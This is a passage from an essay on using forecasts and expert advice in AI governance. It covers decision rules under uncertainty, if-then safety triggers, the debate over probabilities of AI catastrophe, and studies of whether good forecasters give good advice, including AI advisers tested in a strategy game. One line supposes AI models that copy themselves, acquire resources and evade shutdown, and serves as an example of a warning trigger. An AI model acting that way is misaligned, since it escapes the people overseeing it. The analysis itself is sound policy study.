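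But analysts who don't know the minister's decision threshold may spend months on gains in accuracy that can't change the decision. They may also feel unable to mention that audits would be cheaper, or that the minister's question leaves out unreleased models. At the Harvard panel, Ezra Karger, who leads ForecastBench, said that researchers should start with questions policymakers care about, which requires the two groups to talk to each other.

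The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. proposed a role that avoids some of these problems. In his book *The Honest Broker* (2007), an "honest broker" sets out the available options so that decision makers can choose according to their own values. The book distinguishes this role from that of a "science arbiter", who answers decision makers' factual questions, and an "issue advocate", who argues for one course of action. The Office of Technology Assessment worked much like an honest broker for the US Congress from 1972 until 1995, when Congress stopped funding it. Its reports described policy options without recommending one.

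An honest broker could tell the minister about audits without recommending them, but still has to decide which options to include. Readers might disagree about whether including a total ban on AI is thorough or absurd. A minister with an hour to decide may also need a recommendation, and a broker who refuses to give one leaves that to lobbyists. Governments can reduce this problem by letting advisers make recommendations, as long as the advisers give their estimates first and separately.

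### Can anyone be good at weighing values?

If some people weigh values better than others, a minister would want to know who they are. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Moral Experts* (1972) that such people could exist, because someone who knows the arguments, understands the concepts and has time to collect the facts should reach sound moral conclusions more often than someone who doesn't.

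Skill at weighing values is hard to prove. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's record against the weather, but no event will show that preventing a death is worth $20 million rather than $10 million. Training doesn't reliably remove even obvious faults. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order in which philosophers read moral dilemmas swayed their judgments about as much as other people's. Popularity is also a poor substitute for a record. *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice slightly above that of a New York Times ethics columnist, which could mean that the advice was wise or only that it was well written.

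Parts of the skill can still have a track record. An examiner can check whether an adviser values a life similarly across decisions, except where there is a good reason not to, and can count how many of the affected groups' objectives the adviser thinks of unprompted. Advisers could also predict how nurses or software developers would rank approval, audits and no rule, and the examiner could score those predictions against a survey.

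These tests can catch advisers who are muddled or ignorant of other people's concerns, but they can't show whose concerns should count for more, so an adviser who consistently gave no weight to foreigners' deaths could pass them all. Even an adviser with proven moral expertise would not have been elected to make the choice. It therefore makes sense to ask advisers to state their values clearly, and to trust them much less on values than on forecasts backed by a good record.

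### When the adviser is an AI system

A human adviser's values come from a lifetime of experience, while an AI adviser's depend heavily on how its developer trained it, including what the developer wrote about how it should behave. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. Most human advisers don't describe their values in this much detail, but a model may not behave as its document describes, and its values can change when the company updates the model.

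The developer also has an interest in the advice. An approval rule would apply to the company that made the model, and the model's advice might be biased toward lighter rules even if nobody intended it. A minister would be suspicious of advice from an AI company's lobbyist, but might not be suspicious of the same advice from a helpful program. Every copy of the model also has the same values, so ten ministries that used it would all get the same bias, whereas the biases of ten human advisers might partly cancel out.

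A model's agreement with people is only modestly reassuring. In *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (2025), researchers had GPT-4 score climate and sustainability policies on several measures of quality of life, then used the scores to rank the policies. The ranking roughly agreed with their own informed assessment, and they concluded that GPT-4 could provide a starting point for deliberation. But GPT-4 and the researchers could share a bias, and other people might have ranked the policies differently.

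An examiner can measure an AI adviser's values by asking it the same question thousands of times with small changes. If the risk of an incident is 30% and the only options are approval or no rule, the adviser should switch from no rule to approval once an incident counts as a loss of about $67 billion. The examiner can keep the property damage at $20 billion and vary the number of deaths. Switching at 2,000 deaths implies a loss of about $23 million per death, and switching at 8,000 implies about $6 million. Comparing models from several developers would show whether any is unusual. The results may depend on the wording, so the examiner should word the question in many ways.

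Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, told the Harvard panel that she wants to rely on prediction "up to the point of decision" and on human judgment after that. This is harder if the AI system gives a recommendation, because the recommendation already depends on a weighting of values. The person reading it needs to see how the advice would change with other values.

### A table of values and recommendations

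An adviser can provide this with a table instead of a single recommendation. The table below shows which of the three options is best for different values of preventing a death. It uses the earlier assumptions about the incident's damage and what each rule costs and achieves.

| Value of preventing a death | Best choice at a 10% risk | Best choice at a 30% risk | Best choice at a 60% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
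| $2 million | no rule | no rule | audits |
| $10 million | no rule | audits | audits |
| $20 million | audits | audits | approval |
| $40 million | audits | approval | approval |

The minister can find the row that matches their values and the column for the forecast they trust. Two officials who disagree can see whether they differ in their values or their forecasts. If they differ in their forecasts, they should look for better evidence about the risk, but that won't help if they differ in their values.

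An AI system can quickly fill in hundreds of such rows, including ones its developer would not choose, but someone still has to decide what the rows measure. This table covers only deaths and money, so it omits a minister's objection to officials deciding which models people may use. Adding a row for every combination of values would soon make the table unreadable, so the adviser should first ask the affected groups what matters to them, and then show only the values that would change the advice.

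The table can also show when a disagreement about values doesn't change which policy is best. At a 30% risk, audits are the best choice for anyone who values preventing a death at $2.5 million to $30 million, so the two advisers who began with $20 million and $10 million can both recommend audits without settling what a life is worth.

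## Acting when probabilities are unreliable

A table like this helps only a minister who trusts one of its columns. If one adviser puts the probability of a severe AI incident at 5% and another at 60%, and neither has a track record of forecasting similar events, the minister may have no good reason to believe either. The minister can still look for a robust option, one that does tolerably well across the whole range of plausible probabilities.

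### Choosing by regret

An option's regret is the gap between its expected loss and that of the best option available. If the true risk is 60%, the expected loss is 60 with no rule and 40 with approval, so choosing no rule has a regret of 20. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. For risks between 5% and 60%, the regrets are:

| Option | Regret if the risk is 5% | Regret if the risk is 60% | Largest regret |
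|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Approval | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Audits | 1.3 | 3 | 3 |

Each option's loss rises in a straight line with the risk, so its largest regret is at one end of the range. Audits have the smallest maximum regret, so the minister can choose them without deciding which adviser was right. The last column also shows the most a better forecast could be worth. A minister who would otherwise choose audits can gain at most 3 by learning the true risk first, so a study that costs 4 isn't worth buying, whatever it finds.

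The method's weakness is that somebody has to choose the range, which is itself a kind of forecast. If the risk lies between 0% and 15%, having no rule is the best option, with a largest regret of 2 against 3 for audits. If it lies between 5% and 90%, approval is best, with a largest regret of 7.5 against 8 for audits. An adviser might therefore get approval adopted by persuading the minister that a 90% risk is possible, even if the minister doesn't believe the risk is that high.

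The minister's choice can also depend on options that nobody will adopt. Suppose someone proposes a moratorium on new models that would cost 28 and cut the risk by 90%. The minister rejects it because its largest regret over the original range is 23.5. But the moratorium would have been the best option at a 60% risk, so adding it to the list raises the largest regret for audits to 9. The largest regret for approval stays at 7.5, so the minister now prefers approval to audits.

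The calculation also depends on the assumption that audits cut the risk by a third. If they cut it by less than about 26%, approval has the smaller maximum regret. A minister who distrusts forecasts of incidents has at least as much reason to distrust the estimate of how well audits work.

One way to choose the range is to ask advisers how much they don't know. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is for and against an outcome, and counting the rest as ignorance. An adviser's estimate of 30% might reflect 15% for an incident, 35% against and 50% unknown. The risk could then be anywhere from 15% to 65%, which favors audits. The same estimate might instead reflect 6% for, 14% against and 80% unknown, which gives a range of 6% to 86% and narrowly favors approval. Lohn warns that these figures can't always serve as limits on a probability,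 especially when experts contradict each other.

### Robust decision making

The research organization RAND uses a more elaborate method called robust decision making. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions instead of better predictions. Analysts usually predict future conditions and then look for the best action. Robust decision making reverses the order by starting with a proposed strategy and searching for the conditions under which it fails. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* sets out a cycle of four steps, which would apply to the approval example as follows:

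1. **Decision structuring.** The minister's staff list the options, the results that matter and everything they are unsure of, such as the risk and how well audits work.
2. **Case generation.** A computer works out how each option would do under thousands of combinations of those uncertain numbers.
3. **Scenario discovery.** Statistical software finds what the cases in which an option does badly have in common.
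4. **Trade-off analysis.** The minister and other interested groups compare what each option gains and gives up, and either choose one or go back to the first step with a better idea.

In this example, the third step can be done by hand. If the risk can be anywhere from 5% to 60%, and audits can cut it by anything from nothing to a half, then audits fall more than 5 short of the best option only when the risk is above 24% and the audits are weak. Weak here means cutting the risk by less than 10% if it is 30%, or by less than 30% if it is 60%. The policy therefore does badly when incidents are likely and auditors miss things. This suggests a new option of requiring audits but switching to approval if the auditors fail to find flaws that engineers have planted in a test model.

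Finding that option is probably worth more than the calculation itself. Helgeson (2018) points out in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* that methods like this focus more on how people structure a decision than standard decision theory does. But the computer tests only the options people give it.

The method also needs a model of how actions lead to results. Climate planners can start from physics, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI companies, attackers and regulators would respond to a law. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a post on LessWrong, proposes building software models of parts of the problem that many AI governance groups could share. Such models would help identify which assumptions a policy depends on, but running them, even thousands of times, would not show whether those assumptions are true.

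### Reversible choices, hedges and information

A minister needs less confidence to adopt a rule that can be changed next year. Suppose that the costs and risks fall evenly over the three years, that the first year reveals the true risk, and that switching rules is free. Starting with audits then has a largest regret of 1, compared with 3 for permanent audits. Starting with approval has a largest regret of 2.5. If only the approval rule can be temporary, it may therefore be safer than permanent audits.

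A minister who waits a year with no rule before deciding still has a largest regret of 6.7, because the risk may be high during that year. Inaction can also be harder to reverse than action. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall all the copies, but a regulator who blocks a release can allow it later. Regulations can be hard to remove too, so legislators can add a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a fixed date unless they renew it.

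Hedging means also preparing for the main policy to fail. Kayyem told the Harvard Kennedy School panel that disaster managers now judge success by the harm they avoid, such as holding deaths to 4,000 when 100,000 people could have died. Suppose backup systems for hospitals and power grids cost 2 and cut the damage from any incident by a fifth. When backups are an option, the largest regret is 7 for audits alone and 2.7 for audits with backups.

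Assuming that a year would reveal the risk is far too optimistic, because a year without incident provides little evidence. The minister can pay for better evidence, but it may not settle the argument. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Karger describes a project with 22 people who were either skeptical or concerned about AI. The concerned group put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the skeptics put it at 0.1%. The researchers looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two groups' estimates closer. Resolving the best question would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

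That result can help someone decide what evidence to pay for. According to *Comment on "Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop"*, an earlier tournament showed that progress on existing AI benchmarks did little to explain why people disagreed about AI's impact, and forecasters expected AI systems to reach top scores on most of those benchmarks soon. These findings partly inspired the funder Coefficient Giving to pay for better benchmarks.

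### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specific action if a specific condition is met. For example, a government could announce that if any model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, developers must get approval before releasing models with that ability. AI companies' safety policies often take this form. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can sign the same commitment, because those who think the condition is decades away expect the commitment to affect them little until then.

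It is also safer to tie safeguards to a trigger, such as a test result, than to a date. AI matched a top team of virologists years earlier than most people in the biosecurity survey expected. Safeguards scheduled for 2030 would have come almost five years late, while safeguards triggered by the test result could have started at once.

A trigger can fail by coming too late. Suppose a new capability raises the three-year risk from 5% to 60%. At 60%, approval saves 20 over three years, so each year of delay loses about 6.7. If the alarm is false and the risk is still 5%, each year of needless approval wastes 2.5. The government should therefore act once there is more than about a 27% chance that the capability has arrived.

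Delay can also come from the safeguard itself. If approval took 18 months to start, like most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a trigger that went off exactly when the capability arrived would still allow a loss of 10 during the gap, half of what the rule could have prevented. The trigger therefore has to be an earlier warning sign, or the government has to set up the agency in advance so that only the final order waits for the trigger. Acting after release is worse still. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, that were already public. It could do so only because Anthropic controlled access to them, and it couldn't have done the same with published weights.

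A trigger can also be missed. A developer might not test a model that it uses only internally, a model might score below its actual ability, or the test might measure the wrong thing. The virology result shows how hard it is to choose a test. A trigger based on solving laboratory problems would have gone off, but one based on the trial with 153 novices would not have, because models from around the same time didn't significantly help them. The government also has to keep its promise. If the condition is met just before an election or during a race with a rival country, officials may decide that the test was flawed.

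### Should probabilities of catastrophe guide policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should give no weight to estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They see only past cases, a theory or personal judgment as ways to justify a probability to a skeptic. Insurers can count past car accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike from physics and the frequency of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory for AI. That leaves personal judgment, and people's estimates vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while the median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%.

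Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good forecasting record may not show whom to trust. In it, two forecasters know the true chance of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If they forecast different events, with true chances spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores which is better.

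The trillion figure depends heavily on that setup. About 80,000 would be enough if both forecasters answered the same questions, and about 800 if every question were about an event with a true chance below 1%. So a tournament could be used to identify someone who exaggerates rare risks in general. But it couldn't show that someone who is good at forecasting rare bank failures is also good at forecasting an AI catastrophe, and this part of the argument is much harder to answer.

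Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a probability from someone with a good forecasting record isn't one. They have no such objection to forecasts of AI milestones or economic effects, where a good record is evidence of skill.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) recommends that governments aim instead for resilience, which means acting now to limit the damage from whatever happens later. It calls many of these measures "no regret" policies because they would help however AI develops. Examples are incident reporting, whistleblower protection, early warning systems and more technical expertise in government. Resilience also appeals to people with other priorities. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) presents it as part of a competitive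 national strategy.

The term "no regret" is slightly too strong. The backup systems in the example cost 2 and prevent a fifth of the damage from an incident, so on that benefit alone they pay off only if the risk of an incident is above 10%. If they also prevented 1.5 in losses from storms and ordinary outages, they would pay off at any risk above 2.5%. The best resilience measures have such large side benefits that they are worthwhile under almost any forecast.

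### The case for stating a number

The main reply is that nobody can avoid using probabilities. In the interview, Karger says that people thinking about complex issues implicitly rely on forecasts, and that people debating AI policy usually assume the risk is large enough to matter without saying how large. Others can dispute a figure if it is stated. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, adds that probabilities let people see who has been consistently right about AI progress, and can be used alongside scenario planning.

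The approval example partly supports this reply. A minister who chooses audits over no rule is acting as if the risk is above 9%, and one who chooses audits over approval is acting as if it is below 42%. It is better to state these bounds, because critics can then ask whether the range is reasonable. But the range is wide enough that people who disagree about the exact risk could all accept it.

Uncertainty also weakens some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own claims. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk but, as a reader commented under their essay, it is hard to be confident about what would raise a risk that nobody can estimate. The same reader asked why policies should have to help if the risk is negligible, but not have to help if it is high.

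The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Karger agrees that forecasting isn't the only tool and that policymakers find it hard to rely on a number without an explanation. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) expect tournaments to help mainly through people who keep updating short-range forecasts and so guide small, timely changes in policy. Narayanan and Kapoor could largely accept that view. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and the forecasters behind the "AI 2027" scenario report substantial agreement about near-term policy, although the forecasters expect far faster change than he does.

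### Where the two sides part

The main disagreement is about policies that would help in one future and do harm in another. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of releasing open models. Releasing them spreads power and helps defenders if AI stays controllable, but it could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. The essay recommends cautiously encouraging such releases while preparing to change course.

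There may be no robust option here, so the probability matters. Suppose openness brings a benefit of 5 if AI stays controllable and a harm of 500 if it doesn't. Openness is then better only if the chance of losing control is below about 1%. If we take the tournament's extinction figures as a rough guide to that chance, openness is better at the median superforecaster's 0.38% and restriction is better at the median AI expert's 3%. A government that encourages open models is in effect siding with the superforecasters, even if it never states a probability.

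Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that the two choices don't need equal justification. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), they argue that a measure needs a stronger case the more it relies on anticipated harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The minister's approval rule does the first two. Audits are easier to defend, and the essay lists auditing among the measures that people on both sides already support. An adviser who recommends approval therefore has to take a side in a dispute that recommending audits would largely avoid.

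That side depends partly on values, because someone has to decide how much weight to give freedom from restrictions that may prove unnecessary. It also depends on facts that forecasters can help with. According to the essay, publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions can gain only a little time. Anyone can check that gap every few months. If it grew to three years, the case for approval would be considerably stronger.

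The Forecasting Research Institute, meanwhile, has continued to ask for probabilities of catastrophe, but it now ties them to scenarios. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked for the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answers were:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow to 2030 | If AI progress is rapid to 2030 |
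|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Narayanan and Kapoor's objections apply to every figure in this table. Comparing the columns is more useful than any single figure, because it gives a reason to watch the speed of AI development and prepare stronger measures in case progress is rapid.

### What forecasters can still contribute

Forecasting skill is most useful here for timing. A government that needs 18 months to set up a safeguard has to look about 18 months ahead, and there is some evidence that good forecasters can. Paal's *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making* describes a Norwegian tournament whose 240 questions took an average of 521 days to resolve, about four times as long as those in the Good Judgment Project. Relative to others, its best forecasters scored about as well as that project's superforecasters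 had with their initial forecasts. But the questions concerned defense and security, and forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. Tetlock's earlier research also found that experts did little better than guessing when forecasting more than five years ahead.

Forecasters can also help choose triggers. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts on AI risk which early events would most change the probability of a later one. A trigger has to predict the danger but doesn't have to cause it, so confounding matters much less here. In Karger's project, one promising trigger was an independent evaluator concluding that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The skeptics gave this only about a 1% chance of happening by 2030, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%.

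Finally, a good forecaster should be able to tell a minister which questions forecasting cannot answer. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament barely changed either side's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. For a minister who asks for the chance of extinction by 2100, a wide range and a list of the evidence that would narrow it may be more useful than a precise figure.

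## Advisers scored on both forecasts and advice

Forecasters can help with timing and triggers, but that doesn't show that good forecasters give better advice. Testing this requires scoring the same advisers on both, which is rarely possible in politics. It is possible for stock analysts, who predict companies' profits and also recommend shares. Company managers also publish profit forecasts and then decide which businesses to buy. Researchers can now test AI systems by having a model advise a player in a simulated world, then replaying the game without the advice.

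### Stock analysts

Stock analysts forecast annual earnings per share for each company they cover and rate its shares on a scale from "strong buy" to "sell". Loh and Mian (2006), in *Do accurate earnings forecasts facilitate superior investment recommendations?*, compared the accuracy of analysts' forecasts with the returns an investor would have earned by following their ratings. They measured accuracy relative to other analysts covering the same company, because some companies are harder to predict. Ratings from the most accurate fifth of forecasters outperformed those from the least accurate fifth by 1.27% a month, or about 16% a year compounded.

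An earlier draft by Loh and Mian gives more detail on 1,858 analysts between 1994 and 1999. Only 4% of their 56,113 recommendations were unfavorable, so the imaginary investor treated "hold" as "sell" and bet against those shares. Following the most accurate third of analysts returned 7.7% a year more than shares in companies of similar size, while following the least accurate third returned 3.0% less. Ertimur, Sunder and Sunder (2007) found a similar link in *Measure for Measure*, but only for companies whose earnings clearly affect the share price.

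An investor could not have used these results, because they compare forecasts and recommendations from the same period. Nobody knows who the year's best forecasters are until companies have announced their profits, and by then share prices have moved.

The link between accurate forecasts and good advice could appear even if no analyst had any skill. Suppose two analysts toss a coin to decide which of them will be hopeful about a company. The hopeful one forecasts high profits and says "buy", while the other forecasts low profits and says "sell". The shares rise if profits are high and fall if they are low, so whichever analyst makes the better forecast also gives the better advice. That analyst still has only an even chance of doing better the next time they toss.

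Judging AI advisers by the last few years risks the same mistake. Someone who expected rapid progress and called for early regulation may now seem right about both, but the forecast and the advice came from the same view of one period.

A forecasting record is useful to a client only if past accuracy predicts the quality of future advice. Hall and Tacon (2010) tested this in *Forecast accuracy and stock recommendations* by following analysts who had made accurate forecasts in an earlier year. These analysts tended to remain more accurate, but not by enough to make their later recommendations profitable. Choosing analysts who had done well on both forecasts and recommendations didn't help either.

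The draft by Loh and Mian suggests why. They found that good advice persisted only weakly from year to year. If one analyst's recommendations earned 10 percentage points more than another's in one year, the expected advantage the next year was less than one point.

Other researchers have found some persistence in analysts' accuracy. In *Lured by the Consensus*, Michaely, Rubin and colleagues (2017) used data from 1992 to 2015 and divided the analysts covering each company into a more accurate and a less accurate half. Analysts in the more accurate half were about four percentage points more likely than average to be in it again the following year. Accuracy also carried over a little from one company to another.

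That advantage is small, but it was useful. Michaely and colleagues studied analysts who changed their rating of a company in the month it announced its annual earnings. An investor who bought the shares upgraded by the more accurate half of the analysts, and bet against the shares they downgraded, would have earned 0.85% over the following month. Doing the same with every analyst's changes would have earned 0.36%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

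CXO Advisory's *Which Analysts Pick Good Stocks?* summarizes another positive result, from a 2010 paper by Daniel Kreutzmann and Oliver Pucker. They predicted each analyst's accuracy from past forecasts and eight characteristics. Shares that the most promising fifth of analysts rated "buy" beat market benchmarks by 7.5% a year before trading costs.

These studies don't necessarily contradict Hall and Tacon, because they used different methods. Michaely and colleagues looked at changes in ratings, which contain fresher information than the ratings themselves, and measured returns over one month. They also examined only companies with at least four accurate analysts, and averaged those analysts' opinions. An average can be informative even when each analyst's record is a weak predictor of how good their advice is, so a forecasting record may be more useful for choosing a panel of advisers than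 for choosing a single adviser.

### Why good forecasts don't always become good recommendations

Stock analysts may not make proper use of their own forecasts. In *How Do Analysts Use Their Earnings Forecasts in Generating Stock Recommendations?*, Bradshaw (2004) worked out what each company would be worth if the analysts' earnings forecasts were right. Their recommendations followed these values less closely than they followed simple rules of thumb, such as favoring companies with high expected long-term growth. Investors would have earned more by putting the analysts' forecasts into a standard valuation formula than by taking their advice.

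This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use forecasters' predictions without relying on their judgment. A minister could take the 30% forecast of a severe AI incident from a good forecaster and calculate the expected losses separately. But there is no equivalent for AI laws of the well-established formula for valuing a company.

Hall and Tacon also found that analysts, regardless of how accurately they forecast, tended to recommend shares that were already rising and were expensive relative to the company's accounts. This habit may have made their advice worse. An adviser on AI could similarly favor licensing in every situation, and more accurate forecasts would not correct that.

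Fang and Yasuda (2014), in *Are Stars' Opinions Worth More?*, point out that analysts can use favorable recommendations to please the companies they cover, because a recommendation is an opinion, while anyone can check a forecast. Many studies have found that analysts whom investors vote the best in their industry make better earnings forecasts, but researchers disagree about whether they also make better recommendations. An adviser who hopes to work for an AI company has a similar reason to forecast honestly but recommend something the company would like.

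In most respects, stock advice should be a good place to look for a link between forecasting and advice. The options are fixed, the investor mainly wants money, and buying a few shares doesn't change the company's profits. An adviser on AI governance has to find options and weigh several values, and the recommended law is supposed to change the outcome, so the link could easily be weaker.

Good advice can also fail to make money in the stock market, because a recommendation to buy is profitable only if other investors haven't already acted on the same information. A minister can benefit from an accurate forecast even if everyone else has read it, so the analysts' disappointing results don't prove that accurate forecasts are of little use to governments.

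### Company managers

Company managers are more like ministers than analysts are, because they make large decisions that are hard to reverse. In *Management Forecast Quality and Capital Investment Decisions*, Goodman, Neamtiu and colleagues (2013) studied American companies whose managers publish forecasts of their companies' earnings. They measured the accuracy of these forecasts over three years and then how well the companies invested, to test whether a manager's forecasting record could help predict the quality of later decisions.

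The researchers judged acquisitions by how the buyer's share price moved in the three days around the announcement, whether the buyer later wrote down the value of what it had bought, which usually means it had paid too much, and whether it sold the acquired business within three years. They judged capital spending by whether a company invested about as much as its opportunities seemed to justify.

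The table shows how much better a company did if its managers' forecasting accuracy was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between companies. Each figure is the published estimate multiplied by the standard deviation of accuracy.

| Result | Average | Change with more accurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Share price reaction to an acquisition | +0.7% | +0.4 percentage points |
| Change in return on assets after an acquisition | −2.5 percentage points | +0.7 percentage points |
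| Chance of a later write-down | 27.7% | −2.1 percentage points |
| Chance of selling the acquired business | 18.8% | −1.5 percentage points |
| Chance that capital spending was close to the expected level | 50.3% | +1.2 percentage points |

These changes are all in the right direction, but they are small. Share price reactions had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, and most of that variation is unrelated to forecasting accuracy. If two otherwise similar companies each announced an acquisition, the one whose managers' forecasts were a standard deviation more accurate would get the better reaction only about 52% of the time. Two of the results are also fragile. The result for return on assets narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The result for share prices covers 948 acquisitions, each the company's first in at least five years, and it disappears when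 the sample includes every acquisition.

The link depended on how similar the decision was to what the managers had been forecasting. More accurate forecasting was associated with a share price reaction about 0.9 percentage points better when managers bought a company in their own industry, but the estimate was slightly negative when they bought one in a different industry. Goodman and colleagues also found a stronger link when the buyer's share price tended to move with those of companies in the target's industry.

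An adviser with an excellent record of predicting benchmark scores knows something about AI models, but may know very little about how a regulator hires inspectors. A record of predicting how agencies carry out new laws might be a better guide to the quality of an adviser's advice about a licensing agency.

The link could also arise because some businesses are more predictable than others, which would make both forecasting and investing easier. Goodman and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of outside analysts' forecasts and the volatility of each company's earnings, and the link remained. However, they could not separate a manager's skill from the quality of the company's information systems. The same problem arises with an AI forecaster, whose record depends partly on its search tools. A government that uses the model without those tools may get worse forecasts than the record suggests.

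Managers can also influence whether their forecasts come true, for example by delaying an expense to reach the promised profit. An AI company that forecasts how many incidents it will report can similarly influence that number. Its forecasting record would be less informative than that of an outsider, who has no control over the result.

Perhaps the most encouraging finding is that forecasting accuracy helped to predict write-downs, sales of acquired businesses and the quality of capital spending even after the researchers controlled for the company's past record on each. Most AI advisers have no comparable record of past decisions, so even a weak signal could be useful.

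### AI advisers in a simulated world

The most direct comparison for AI systems comes from the strategy game Freeciv, already familiar from the tests of causal forecasts. Li and colleagues built CivWorldBench, released in October 2026, from 475 game worlds, each with between three and ten civilizations run by the game's own software. At four points in each game, a language model reads reports on the current state of the world and two earlier ones, together with a summary of events in between. It then answers questions at three levels:

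1. **Forecasting.** The model predicts quantities, such as a civilization's population or number of cities, and the chances of events, such as the capture of a city.
2. **Inferring hidden facts.** It works out which rulers are most aggressive or most interested in trade, and hidden rules, such as how often disasters happen.
3. **Predicting interventions.** It predicts what would follow if somebody changed the game, for example by destroying cities or making a ruler more aggressive.

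The researchers can check the second level because the game stores the hidden facts. They check the third by comparing a changed copy of the saved game with an unchanged one.

Most of the eleven models tested could usually tell whether a change would make a quantity rise or fall, but the models were bad at judging by how much. Always predicting no effect would have beaten all eleven on the main measure of effect size in the standard version of the test. The models also reacted about as strongly to trivial changes as to important ones. An adviser with this fault might correctly predict that approval would reduce the risk of an AI incident, but recommend it even when the reduction was too small to outweigh the drawbacks.

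Li and colleagues then tested four of the models as advisers to a player that controlled one civilization. The player was always Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and one of the advisers was another copy of that model. In each of 36 worlds, the player had already made a plan. It reviewed the plan once without help and once per adviser, with that adviser's forecasts and advice, and could revise the plan each time. The researchers ran every final plan four times for 20 turns and compared the civilization's scores.

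The percentages below show how much of the gap each adviser closed between a simple baseline, such as extending current trends, and an estimate of the best achievable result. The gain is the game score of the advised plan minus the score of the plan the player had reviewed alone.

| Adviser | Forecasting | Hidden facts | Interventions | Gain from advice | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
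| Kimi K3 | 36.6% | 2.8% | 26.7% | −0.66 | −2.70 to 1.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 19.7% | 37.7% | +1.28 | −0.47 to 3.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.7% | 26.0% | 19.0% | +1.40 | −0.26 to 3.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24.1% | 12.3% | 19.7% | +0.19 | −1.38 to 1.69 |

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the best forecaster of the four but gave the least helpful advice. The interval for each adviser's effect includes zero, so the test can't show that any single adviser helped or did harm. Opus's lead over Kimi is clearer, at 1.94 points (interval 0.55 to 3.54). Sol's lead over Kimi is slightly larger but less certain (interval −0.11 to 4.33). The gains are also small compared with the roughly 160 points that civilizations finished with in a longer version of the test.

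Kimi's lead in forecasting is uncertain too. To save money, Li and colleagues tested Opus and Sol on only a tenth of the questions, and Kimi was just three percentage points ahead of Opus.

Li and colleagues suggest that the value of advice depends on the skills that ordinary forecasting leaves out. The table supports this for hidden facts, where the four advisers rank in the same order as they do for advice, but not for interventions as a whole, where Sol came last despite giving the most helpful advice. With only four advisers, any one measure has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the advice ranking by luck, and the benchmark has several measures. The theory is plausible, but it needs a test with many more advisers.

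In the longer test, the same player received advice throughout turns 60 to 210 in 76 worlds. Advice from a copy of its own model was associated with a gain of 6.5 points, and advice from Kimi with a gain of 3.3. Kimi, the better forecaster, again seemed less helpful, but the intervals for both gains are wide and include zero.

Li and colleagues got a stronger and possibly more useful result by pooling the four advisers' plans with the player's original and self-reviewed plans. In each world, they picked the plan that did best in two of its four runs and scored it on the other two. Including the advisers' plans raised the score by 2.36 points (interval 0.80 to 4.19). When they picked the plan using the advisers' forecasts instead of trial runs, there was no clear gain for any of the four advisers, which suggests that the advisers could come up with good plans but couldn't reliably tell which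 ones were good.

That is a problem for governments, which can rarely try a law several times before choosing it. But it suggests asking AI systems for options even when their forecasts of each option's effects are unreliable, then choosing among the options another way, such as through small trials.

### Two pieces of advice from the game

Li and colleagues describe two cases in which the forecast and the advice differed in quality. In the first, enemy troops threatened the player's nine cities. The player planned to abandon two of them because an in-game calculator gave a 100% chance of losing them. Opus pointed out that this was the chance of losing each city if the enemy attacked it, and that an attack was far from certain. It recommended spending the remaining gold on a defender for a third city in more immediate danger.

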